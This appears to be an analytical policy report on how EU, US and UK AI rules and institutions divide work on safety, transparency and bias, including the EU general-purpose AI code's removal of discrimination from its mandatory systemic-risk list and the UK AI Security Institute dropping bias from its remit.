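Measuring bias often requires information that privacy law restricts. A company cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows or can estimate each person's ethnicity. EU data-protection law gives special protection to data on characteristics such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

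The European Union's reason for the extension is that bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems that are not high-risk. It gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, which, if biased, could shut some groups out of public services.

The conditions are strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It has to limit reuse and control access, record why the processing was strictly necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not transmit the data to other parties or give them access.

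Each of these conditions protects the people whose ethnicity or health is recorded in the data. But the ban on access by others seems to prevent a company from giving the raw data to an outside auditor under this permission. The company could still publish error rates for each group, but outsiders would have to take them on trust. Because the data must be deleted, a company that adds a safety filter a year after correcting the bias may also need to collect the data again to find out whether the filter has undone the correction. The rule therefore makes bias easier to detect but limits how far anyone outside the company can verify the result. A secure arrangement for auditors might ease this conflict, so it is not necessarily a strict trade-off.

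For most organisations, Article 4a is also only a permission. The new paragraph covering deployers and other AI systems states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so a company that suspects an embarrassing result can lawfully decide not to check, unless another law requires it to.

### What applies now

The AI Act joins safety and bias more closely than most company policies do, although the amendments have postponed the articles that join them. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies.

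| Provision | Main concern | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to process sensitive data under Article 4a | Bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and disclosing deepfakes | Transparency | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August | Transparency | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Safety and rights | 2 December 2026 |
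| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as hiring | All three | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | All three | 2 August 2028 |

The law firms Mayer Brown (2026) and COBALT both stress that the amendments left the main disclosure duties on schedule. So a job applicant in the EU is now entitled to know that a recruitment chatbot is a machine, but the Act will not require the chatbot's maker to check it for bias for another year. Discrimination and data-protection law apply in the meantime. Companies also have 16 months when they may use sensitive data to look for bias in hiring software before Article 10 requires them to look for it. The EU intended this as time to prepare.

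A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant deadline can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The hospital could therefore buy a scan-reading model in 2029 whose maker never had to examine it for bias under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

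The new ban on sexual images is harder to place in one category, because it addresses a harm that falls unequally on women and men through methods familiar to safety teams. The EU justifies the ban as protection against violence that particularly affects women, and against severe risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers systems designed to make such images, and systems that can foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The EU's suggested safeguards include filters and refusal training, which developers also use to stop models from giving weapons instructions.

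Two other amendments affect whether the AI Act or product law covers these issues. The Commission may now exempt a product from particular AI Act requirements if existing product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as those requirements do. On that wording, a medical-device rule that protected patients but ignored bias could not replace the duty to examine data for bias. How bias will be handled in machinery is less certain. The EU has removed machinery from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent "health and safety requirements" into machinery law by August 2028. Those rules must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, but the Commission will have to decide how much of the work on bias counts as health and safety.

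The Omnibus also clarifies that the bodies that enforce equality law can request documents companies produce under the AI Act, but must do so through the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. That authority must respond without undue delay, and the two must cooperate. Equality bodies keep any power they already have to ask companies directly. Separate bodies therefore still enforce the two sets of rules, but the law lets them use the same documents. Those documents help an equality body only if somebody has measured what it needs to know.

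### American states: one concern at a time

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the clearest examples are state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk from frontier models, mostly by requiring disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A risk is catastrophic under the law if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, so the hospital's 80 missed diagnoses would not qualify.

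New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to test for discrimination.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both aim to improve safety by requiring transparency. Their titles obscure this similarity, since SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education. Both are based on the idea that a developer that has to describe its precautions publicly will take better ones, or at least that outsiders will notice if it doesn't. Because the laws require companies to disclose safety work, they are poor examples of transparency as an independent workstream.

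Colorado's 2024 act focused instead on bias, requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026), Colorado has since repealed the act and passed a more limited law, which regulates "automated decision-making technology" and avoids mentioning discrimination. Observers have seen this as a response to complaints from industry and to a federal executive order that threatened to withhold some funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

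California's law on catastrophic risk is in force, while Colorado's law on discrimination has been repealed. This is weak evidence for the argument that separate programmes protect whichever aim is still in political favour, because the two laws differed in much more than subject. Colorado's covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about people, whereas California's main duties fall on a handful of very large developers. Businesses therefore had more reason to fight Colorado's law. The repeal removed a specific duty to look for discrimination in advance, but discrimination is still illegal, because civil-rights law applies to employers whether or not they use software. Some local rules still impose a duty to check in advance, including New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring tools.

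Other countries divide the three differently. Chee notes that China's rules on AI-generated content prohibit material that propagates ethnic discrimination, along with material that propagates terrorism or violence or threatens national security. A Chinese developer could use one content filter for all of these, but the filter would not stop a model from rejecting one group's loan applications too often.

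### Counting the rules

Any single law may be unrepresentative, so researchers also compare many at once. Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks technology regulation worldwide, compared 11 sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions: the EU, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina, China and South Korea. It tagged every provision with one of more than 70 types of requirement. It then matched each type to one of the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and found that accountability was a priority everywhere. Accountability applies to safety, transparency and bias alike, so this finding doesn't show which one governments regulate most.

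Any count of this kind depends on how the researchers classify provisions that serve more than one purpose. Fritz and Giardini (2024) explain in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* that the project's scheme gives similar rules a common label even when countries use different words. That makes laws easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide which label fits. An SB 53 safety report could count as transparency because it is a disclosure, or as safety because of its content. The bias examination in Article 10 could count under discrimination, safety or data quality.

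Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including design requirements entered into force* classifies Articles 12, 13(1) and 14 of the AI Act as a "design requirement", although Article 13(1) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Someone who searched the database only for transparency rules could miss it. The entry also records these requirements as having entered into force with a grace period, although the Omnibus mainly delayed them. A count of entries like this one can therefore rise when a government postpones a duty.

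If a count found far more AI rules on safety than on discrimination, the reason might be that governments care less about discrimination by AI. Or they might have needed fewer new rules, because many countries already had laws against discrimination in hiring, lending and housing when AI arrived, whereas few had laws about models that help build weapons. The count could also be higher for safety because the researcher defined the term broadly. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an international policy discussion named "safety" and "security" as terms whose meanings shift and for which they wanted shared definitions.

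Counting also gives every provision the same weight. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself counts as one, and so might the whole of Article 9, which could take a company's staff years of work. Counting also leaves out who enforces the rules, how large the fines are and whether companies comply, so one actively enforced ban on discrimination could have more effect than fifty reporting duties that nobody checks.

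## The dispute over discrimination in the EU code for general-purpose AI

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but a later draft removed it from the list. Finished laws seldom show why a harm was put in one category and not another, but the code's drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, with notes on what they had changed.

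The code is voluntary. It helps developers of general-purpose models show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, although signing it does not prove that they do. The Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025.

### The three chapters

The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, though some open-source models are exempt from the transparency chapter. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

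*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's final text. Under the transparency chapter, developers document each model and give parts of the documentation to the AI Office on request. Other parts go to "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. These companies can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's limitations and comply with the Act, and developers normally have 14 days to answer. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing any of this, so transparency here mostly means informing regulators and business customers.

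The copyright chapter asks developers for a policy on complying with EU copyright law, and has no bearing on the dispute.

One working group wrote the transparency and copyright chapters, and three others wrote the safety and security chapter. None of the four groups had bias as its subject. Discrimination had to qualify as a systemic risk to get more than a line in a documentation form.

### When discrimination left the list

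The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the first draft's six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

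Critics already thought the list leaned too far towards safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, complained in the first point of its submission that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current, evidenced risks to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was harsher. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) called loss of control speculative and the risks from biological and similar weapons remote, and considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded than the rest.

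But Hugging Face, a critic of the list, also asked how either of them related to anything a developer could measure in a model outside a particular deployment. This is a serious problem for discrimination, because whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends partly on the employer's instructions and its cutoff score for rejecting people, and the developer may know neither. This is probably the best practical argument for leaving discrimination to the rules on finished products.

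Hugging Face suspected that the drafters had favoured risks already covered in the largest developers' own safety frameworks to make those companies more likely to agree. The overlap is real, but it would also exist if the drafters and the companies simply thought these were the worst risks. Hugging Face has its own interest in the dispute, since it speaks for smaller and open-source developers who would find such tests expensive.

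The third draft removed discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, although some accounts date the removal to the second. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, still lists "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The drafters had narrowed the risk to *illegal* discrimination, and excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. Their examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to many products.

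For each risk they identified, developers had to define a level they would consider unacceptable, at least without safeguards, and justify their choice. If illegal discrimination had stayed on the list, signatories would therefore have had to say in advance how much of it was too much, which most companies' frameworks do not do.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the same drafters published in March, moved "risk to non-discrimination" to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration".

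| Version | Risks on the main list | Where discrimination appears |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the main list, if illegal and large-scale |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Among optional risks |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Among examples that developers must draw on when looking for further risks |

The number fell from six to five when automated AI research was merged into "loss of human oversight", and from five to four when discrimination was removed.

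### Is discrimination specific to the most capable models?

The drafters gave two reasons in a short note. The first was that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This phrase comes from Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.
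- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model.

Discrimination can clearly meet the last two conditions, so the dispute is about the first. If "specific" means that weaker models do not pose the risk at all, discrimination does not meet the condition, because small models and simple hiring software can discriminate too. But the drafters can't have applied this reading strictly to everything else. Their description of harmful manipulation included large-scale fraud, and fraudsters do not need the most advanced model available. A better model adds skill and scale. If that is enough for manipulation, the drafters needed to explain why it is not enough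 for discrimination, and they did not do so in their note.

They had also changed their minds without any change in the law. The second draft included discrimination in its list of risks, and the first consideration it named for choosing them was specificity to high-impact capabilities. But specificity was only one of several considerations, so they may have later decided that they had given it too little weight.

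A hypothetical example shows why the reading matters. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects an extra 5% of qualified applicants from a minority group, and employers use it to screen 10,000 of these applicants a year. It wrongly rejects an extra 500 people. A new model is less biased, with an extra 4%, but it is so much better at the rest of a recruiter's job that employers use it to screen two million, and it wrongly rejects an extra 80,000. The bias is not specific to the new model's capabilities, but most of the harm occurs because those capabilities led employers to rely on it.

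CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), published within days of the draft, argues for counting harm of this kind. The rules already cover only models that are advanced enough, and CDT objects that the drafters added a second condition by requiring each risk to arise from what makes the model advanced. It would rather judge risks by the scale of their impact. That is a reasonable policy, but Article 3(65) itself imposes the second condition, so the drafters could not simply drop it.

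In its other reply, CDT accepts the condition and argues that discrimination can meet it. It cites research on prejudice against African-American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias grows with capability, at least some bias is a frontier problem. One finding about one American dialect does not show that discrimination in general grows with capability, but it is evidence against assuming that better models will be fairer.

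Several of the Act's negotiators objected as well. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that a model can pose systemic risk because of its capabilities or because of its size and reach. It also cites case law that reserves a law's essential rules for the legislature, which would be a problem for a code that narrowed them. The letter is right that the Commission can designate a model because of its reach. But under Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, reach is one way to show that a risk has a significant impact, and the risk must still meet the specificity requirement. The letter does reveal an inconsistency, because the Commission could designate a model on the grounds that so many businesses use it, and the developer could then disregard a harm that is serious for the same reason.

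Recital 110 helps the critics more. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation, but they cannot override its articles. Recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified, and states that systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach. It is hard to conclude from this that discrimination can never be systemic. The drafters did not draw that conclusion, since they left discrimination on the optional list. The recital also says that model fairness influences systemic risk, which is consistent with the idea of bias as a cause of other risks.

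CDT also argued that the draft departed from international consensus, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which covered privacy and environmental risks. This argument is weaker now because the 2026 edition leaves out both, along with bias.

The text alone therefore allowed the drafters to take discrimination off the mandatory list but did not require them to. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis. He finds the definition's wording unclear, including its use of both "high-impact" and "significant impact", and asks whether developers will exploit the ambiguity.

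### Do other laws handle it better?

The drafters' second reason was that some risks they had considered were serious but other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

The AI Act is the important one, and CDT's reply turns on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained component that produces outputs. A system is the product that someone builds around it, such as a recruitment tool. The Act's main duties on bias apply to high-risk systems, so they reach a general-purpose model only indirectly. CDT identifies several gaps:

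- A product built on a biased model may not be high-risk, in which case its maker has no duty under the Act to look for bias.
- The maker of a high-risk product has to manage only those risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or through technical information. CDT argues that a fault in the underlying model would escape this duty.
- The duty to examine data for bias falls on the product's maker, who usually did not collect the model's training data.
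- Only public bodies and some private organisations have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it.

CDT overstates the second point. A recruitment company can't retrain someone else's model, but it can choose a different one, change how its product uses the scores, or warn employers about the problem. The third point is stronger. The March draft asked model developers to document how they looked for biases in their data, but not to share this with downstream providers. Under the final code, downstream providers can request information they need to comply with the Act, which helps if they know what to ask for.

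Another argument for the drafters' position, which CDT doesn't really answer, is that the maker of a hiring tool knows what the tool is for, can measure whom it rejects, and can test the threshold that employers will use. But if fifty companies build on the same biased model, each has to find the same fault separately, and only the model's developer can remove it at the source. The sensible division is for the developer to test for general patterns of bias and for each product's maker to test the product, and neither of the drafters' reasons rules this out.

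The other laws help less. The GDPR mainly covers personal data, and CDT describes its application to AI models as unsettled. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. According to an early civil-society analysis cited by CDT, platforms' assessments concentrated on what users post and neglected risks from the platforms' own algorithms. The Digital Markets Act regulates the conduct of the largest technology companies but does not require them to assess effects on fundamental rights.

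The argument that other laws already deal with discrimination has weakened since March 2025. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule this August, but the high-risk rules for hiring, due at the same time, were delayed until December 2027, which the drafters could not have known. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but it mostly helps people who already suspect unfair treatment.

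### What the final code requires

The final safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires developers to always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks.

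That process starts with a list of risks from the model that might be systemic. When compiling it, developers "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and major accidents. This wording is firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". A developer must consider discrimination but need not conclude that it is a systemic risk.

Bias and opacity appear again in an appendix on *sources* of systemic risk, meaning factors that could contribute to such a risk. Like the second draft, it lists "discriminatory bias" among a model's tendencies and "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among its other properties. The final version added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which were not in the March draft, so the critics may have had some effect.

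Because the code treats bias as a source of risk, it can matter even when discrimination is not on a developer's list of risks. The code's description of harmful manipulation mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion. If a model manipulated members of one religious group more effectively than others, its developer would need to consider this when assessing harmful manipulation, which is a mandatory risk. A hiring model that marked down applicants from the same group would not be covered by that risk.

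### Applying the code to a biased model

Suppose the developer of the new recruitment model in the earlier example has signed the code and knows about the extra 4% of wrongful rejections.

The provider first lists discrimination as a possible systemic risk, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then analyses the risk's nature and sources. Discriminatory bias and the number of businesses using the model are obvious sources. If nobody can explain the model's rankings, that is another source.

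The developer then has to decide whether the risk is systemic. The code gives three essential characteristics of systemic risk, taken from Article 3(65). With two million applicants from the group and many employers involved, the developer would struggle to deny that the risk has a significant impact or could spread at scale. But because the older model was more biased, the developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The code also lists "contributing characteristics", including whether a risk increases with capability or reach and whether it is hard to reverse. These inform the decision, but as the code is worded, they do not make up for a missing essential characteristic.

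If the developer decides that the risk of discrimination is not systemic, the safety chapter doesn't require it to test the model further for that risk or set a limit on it. The developer must still record the key decisions in its risk assessment, and the AI Office can request that record, so the developer would need reasons that could convince a regulator.

The answer might be different if the bias appeared only when the model worked as an autonomous recruiter, searching a candidate's whole online history and conducting interviews. If weaker models did this too poorly for anyone to use them, the developer could hardly deny that the risk was specific to advanced capabilities. It would then have to develop scenarios for the harm, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it was acceptable. If it was not, the developer would have to add safeguards and reassess.

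Signatories must, however, report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. A developer normally has 15 days to report such a breach after learning of its model's involvement, compared with ten for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could therefore legitimately choose not to test for discrimination before release and still have to report it afterwards. CDT cited the reporting duty as evidence that lawmakers meant the code to cover fundamental rights. This is a fair point, although a duty to report a harm does not always imply a duty to test for it. A developer that does not test for discrimination is also less likely to discover incidents it must report.

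### What developers have to publish

The third draft weakened the rule on publication as well as the rule on discrimination. The second draft had required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with some details removed. The third required this only where publication was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The drafters acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, but said they wanted to align the code better with the Act. CDT complained that the change made non-disclosure the default.

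Measure 10.2 of the final code keeps the narrower rule, under which developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summaries include a high-level description of the results and safeguards. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine the safeguards, such as exactly what a filter catches. The third draft had allowed them to remove commercial information only when disclosing it would do commercial harm disproportionate to the benefit to society, but the final measure has no such test.

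Under the code, a developer does not have to publish a report on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This comparison is based on systemic risk, so a new version could be more biased than the last and still be exempt, as long as the extra bias did not increase a systemic risk.

The two changes compound each other. If the recruitment model's developer decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, its report will contain no finding on discrimination, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the developer found no discrimination or did not look for it. The AI Office is better able to tell, because it receives the full framework and can ask for the records behind it.

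### Enforcement and revision

Signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory should have treated discrimination as a systemic risk. It could also settle the question for every developer, including those that have not signed. In the second draft, the Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because the definition must be the same for everyone. The code requires signatories to read it together with any such guidance, so the Office could change how developers treat discrimination without amending the code. The Office could also rewrite the list during a full review of the code, which the third draft recommended every two years. The first review would then fall in July 2027, five months before the high-risk rules for hiring take effect.

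## How governments and AI companies assign the work

When a law requires someone to look for bias, an organisation still has to decide who will do it. Governments and AI companies make that decision when they write remits, fund programmes and choose which test results can hold back a model's release. They usually give reasons for their choices, though observers often suspect other motives.

### Britain's institute drops bias

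In November 2023, the British government gave its new AI Safety Institute work on safety, transparency and bias. The institute was to test models for misuse, loss of control and bias, which its remit grouped with privacy and manipulation as effects on society. The government expected it to study these effects partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people used the models. It also made exchanging information between companies, governments and the public one of the institute's three core functions.

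The UK government was less committed to this arrangement than the remit suggests. When it introduced the international AI safety summit it hosted the same month, it said that existing international processes and national policies were the best places to deal with bias and discrimination. But its announcement of the institute, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised work on "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

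Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government announced in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

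Those two statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal topics, including the risk that AI would reinforce biases when transport or emergency services used it. But the remit described what the institute planned to do. If it had done little work on bias by 2025, Kyle could drop the subject without changing much of its staff's work.

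### Stated and suspected reasons

Kyle explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better described an institute concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and matched what the public expected of it (Kyle, 2025). He also cited a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security, and said other programmes in the department would deal with bias. This is the argument from specialisation. Kyle offered no evidence about public expectations and did not explain why an institute with several teams could not keep one for bias.

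A year later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave a similar account to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Narayan had not been in post at the time and called the account second-hand. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the new name reflected AI's growing implications for national security and had probably also helped the institute recruit certain kinds of people.

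Meyer suspected a diplomatic motive. A British institute that studied bias might have been awkward for a government seeking good relations with Washington. Donald Trump had recently revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and in the week of the renaming, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Meyer also pointed to a similarity between Kyle's promise to "unleash AI and grow the economy" and the Paris speech of the American vice-president, JD Vance, who had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The timing and the similar language are circumstantial evidence, and the government said it had refused to sign because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

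Inferences of this kind can be wrong. Meyer also thought that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on loss of control, but it kept that subject when it dropped bias. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves. Narayan later told the committee about an alignment research fund that Britain and partner countries pay for.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected at once. In 2023 the government had listed it among the organisations whose work AISI would build on. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms, "if not in AISI". Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, citing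 scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact was more worried about transparency. Dudfield argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms would settle the question in private.

### What became of the programmes Kyle named

In his letter, Kyle answered Birtwistle's question by naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on "AI assurance", which means measuring and demonstrating an AI system's trustworthiness.

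The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, in 2023, so it was not a replacement for work the institute gave up. The competition paid four projects a little over £465,000 in total and ended in March 2025, the month after the letter. DSIT's report on the findings, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), does not name a successor.

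In one of these low-budget projects, Coefficient Systems, a software company, tested how nine large language models ranked job applicants. The team generated nearly identical CVs, changed the names to suggest different ethnic groups and genders, and had each model rank them 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a human-resources role and men for a software-engineering role. Averaging the results across jobs could have hidden both preferences. The AI Security Institute examines the same kind of general language model for other dangers.

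King's College London studied a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the researchers found that it performed worse for people with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The training data also reflected a history of identifying cardiac arrest less reliably in women. The team redesigned the model to perform consistently for patients with short records, and added clinical guidelines to counter the historical bias. Clinicians who reviewed test cases agreed with the improved model about 90% of the time. Agreement with clinicians is weaker evidence than correct predictions, particularly where clinicians' own habits are part of the problem. The project was part of a fairness programme but dealt with patients' survival, which shows how little the department's division of labour matched the harms.

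The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, also found a security problem while testing for bias in FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news as positive or negative. It found no significant disparity between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world. But adding a strongly positive sentence or a large number to a text could change its classification, which someone could exploit to mislead investors.

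AI assurance, Kyle's other programme, has grown, but bias is a small part of its plans. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out how the government hopes to build a profession of independent AI auditors, with a code of ethics and eventually certificates. It mentions bias audits as one example of their work. Its largest new commitment, about 24 times what the Fairness Innovation Challenge spent, is an £11 million fund for ways to identify and address risks from "high-capability AI systems". An applicant could presumably propose a test for bias in a highly capable model, but the fund's stated purpose doesn't require this.

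The programme was still running in mid-2026. In June, *Computer Weekly*'s *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported that the government had launched the planned consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the AI Security Institute helps to lead the consortium's work on innovation and measurement. The institute therefore helps to shape assurance, even though Kyle removed bias from its remit partly on the ground that assurance would cover it.

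### Who is responsible in Britain now

In July 2026, the government broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), it moved the AI Security Institute and overall AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and spread DSIT's other functions across several departments. The document did not specify which department would take over AI assurance. In the same reorganisation, the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry. Had it stayed, it would have shared a department with the AI Security Institute, though nothing suggests that ministers meant to separate AI from equality.

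The government therefore relies mainly on existing law, and the bodies that enforce it, to deal with bias. Narayan told the human rights committee that discrimination law applies to AI as it does to any other statistical method, and that organisations that use AI remain accountable for discriminatory results. The minister hoped that the equality regulator looked at AI as one possible cause of discrimination among others. Asked whether the government had fully analysed the gaps in AI regulation, Narayan had "not seen a single look" of that kind. Ministers had instead looked for gaps in particular areas, such as online safety, and acted on the one they found there.

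Under this arrangement, the AI Security Institute can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, because developers give it access. Regulators mostly assess compliance afterwards, as Narayan acknowledged. Government testers can therefore find a security risk before the public uses the model, while regulators will usually look into bias in the same model only after someone complains, a difference that none of the documents defends.

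The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. It also found that developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to find faults. People often do not know that AI has affected a decision about them, so regulation that relies on complaints misses many harms. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that the AI Security Institute has no statutory power and depends on developers' co-operation.

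The committee proposed a single AI regulator and a law covering the whole supply chain. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the proposal would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including systems that could escape human control. The committee started from concerns about equality and privacy but came to include loss of control as well. Anyone who defines harm as a violation of rights will tend to do the same, because a catastrophe would violate many rights.

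Another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, focused on safety. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any power to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims or stop a release. None of the ten is explicitly about bias, though the committee did recommend a framework of digital rights alongside its safety measures. The two committees divided the subject much as the government does, but both concluded that voluntary access is not enough.

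The government had two months to answer the human rights committee. It made no commitments by the deadline, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That wording is broad enough for a minister to include bias again.

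### The United States redefines bias

The American government also renamed its institute in 2025, but it kept one kind of bias on the institute's agenda and gave it more prominence. The US AI Safety Institute had opened within NIST after President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said he did so because people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would work with companies on voluntary standards and focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

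The following month, the White House told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, in the same AI Action Plan that ordered the changes to NIST's framework. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated about four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CAISI, whose name no longer included the word "safety", published this alongside results on hacking and security, treating political bias as a matter of national security.

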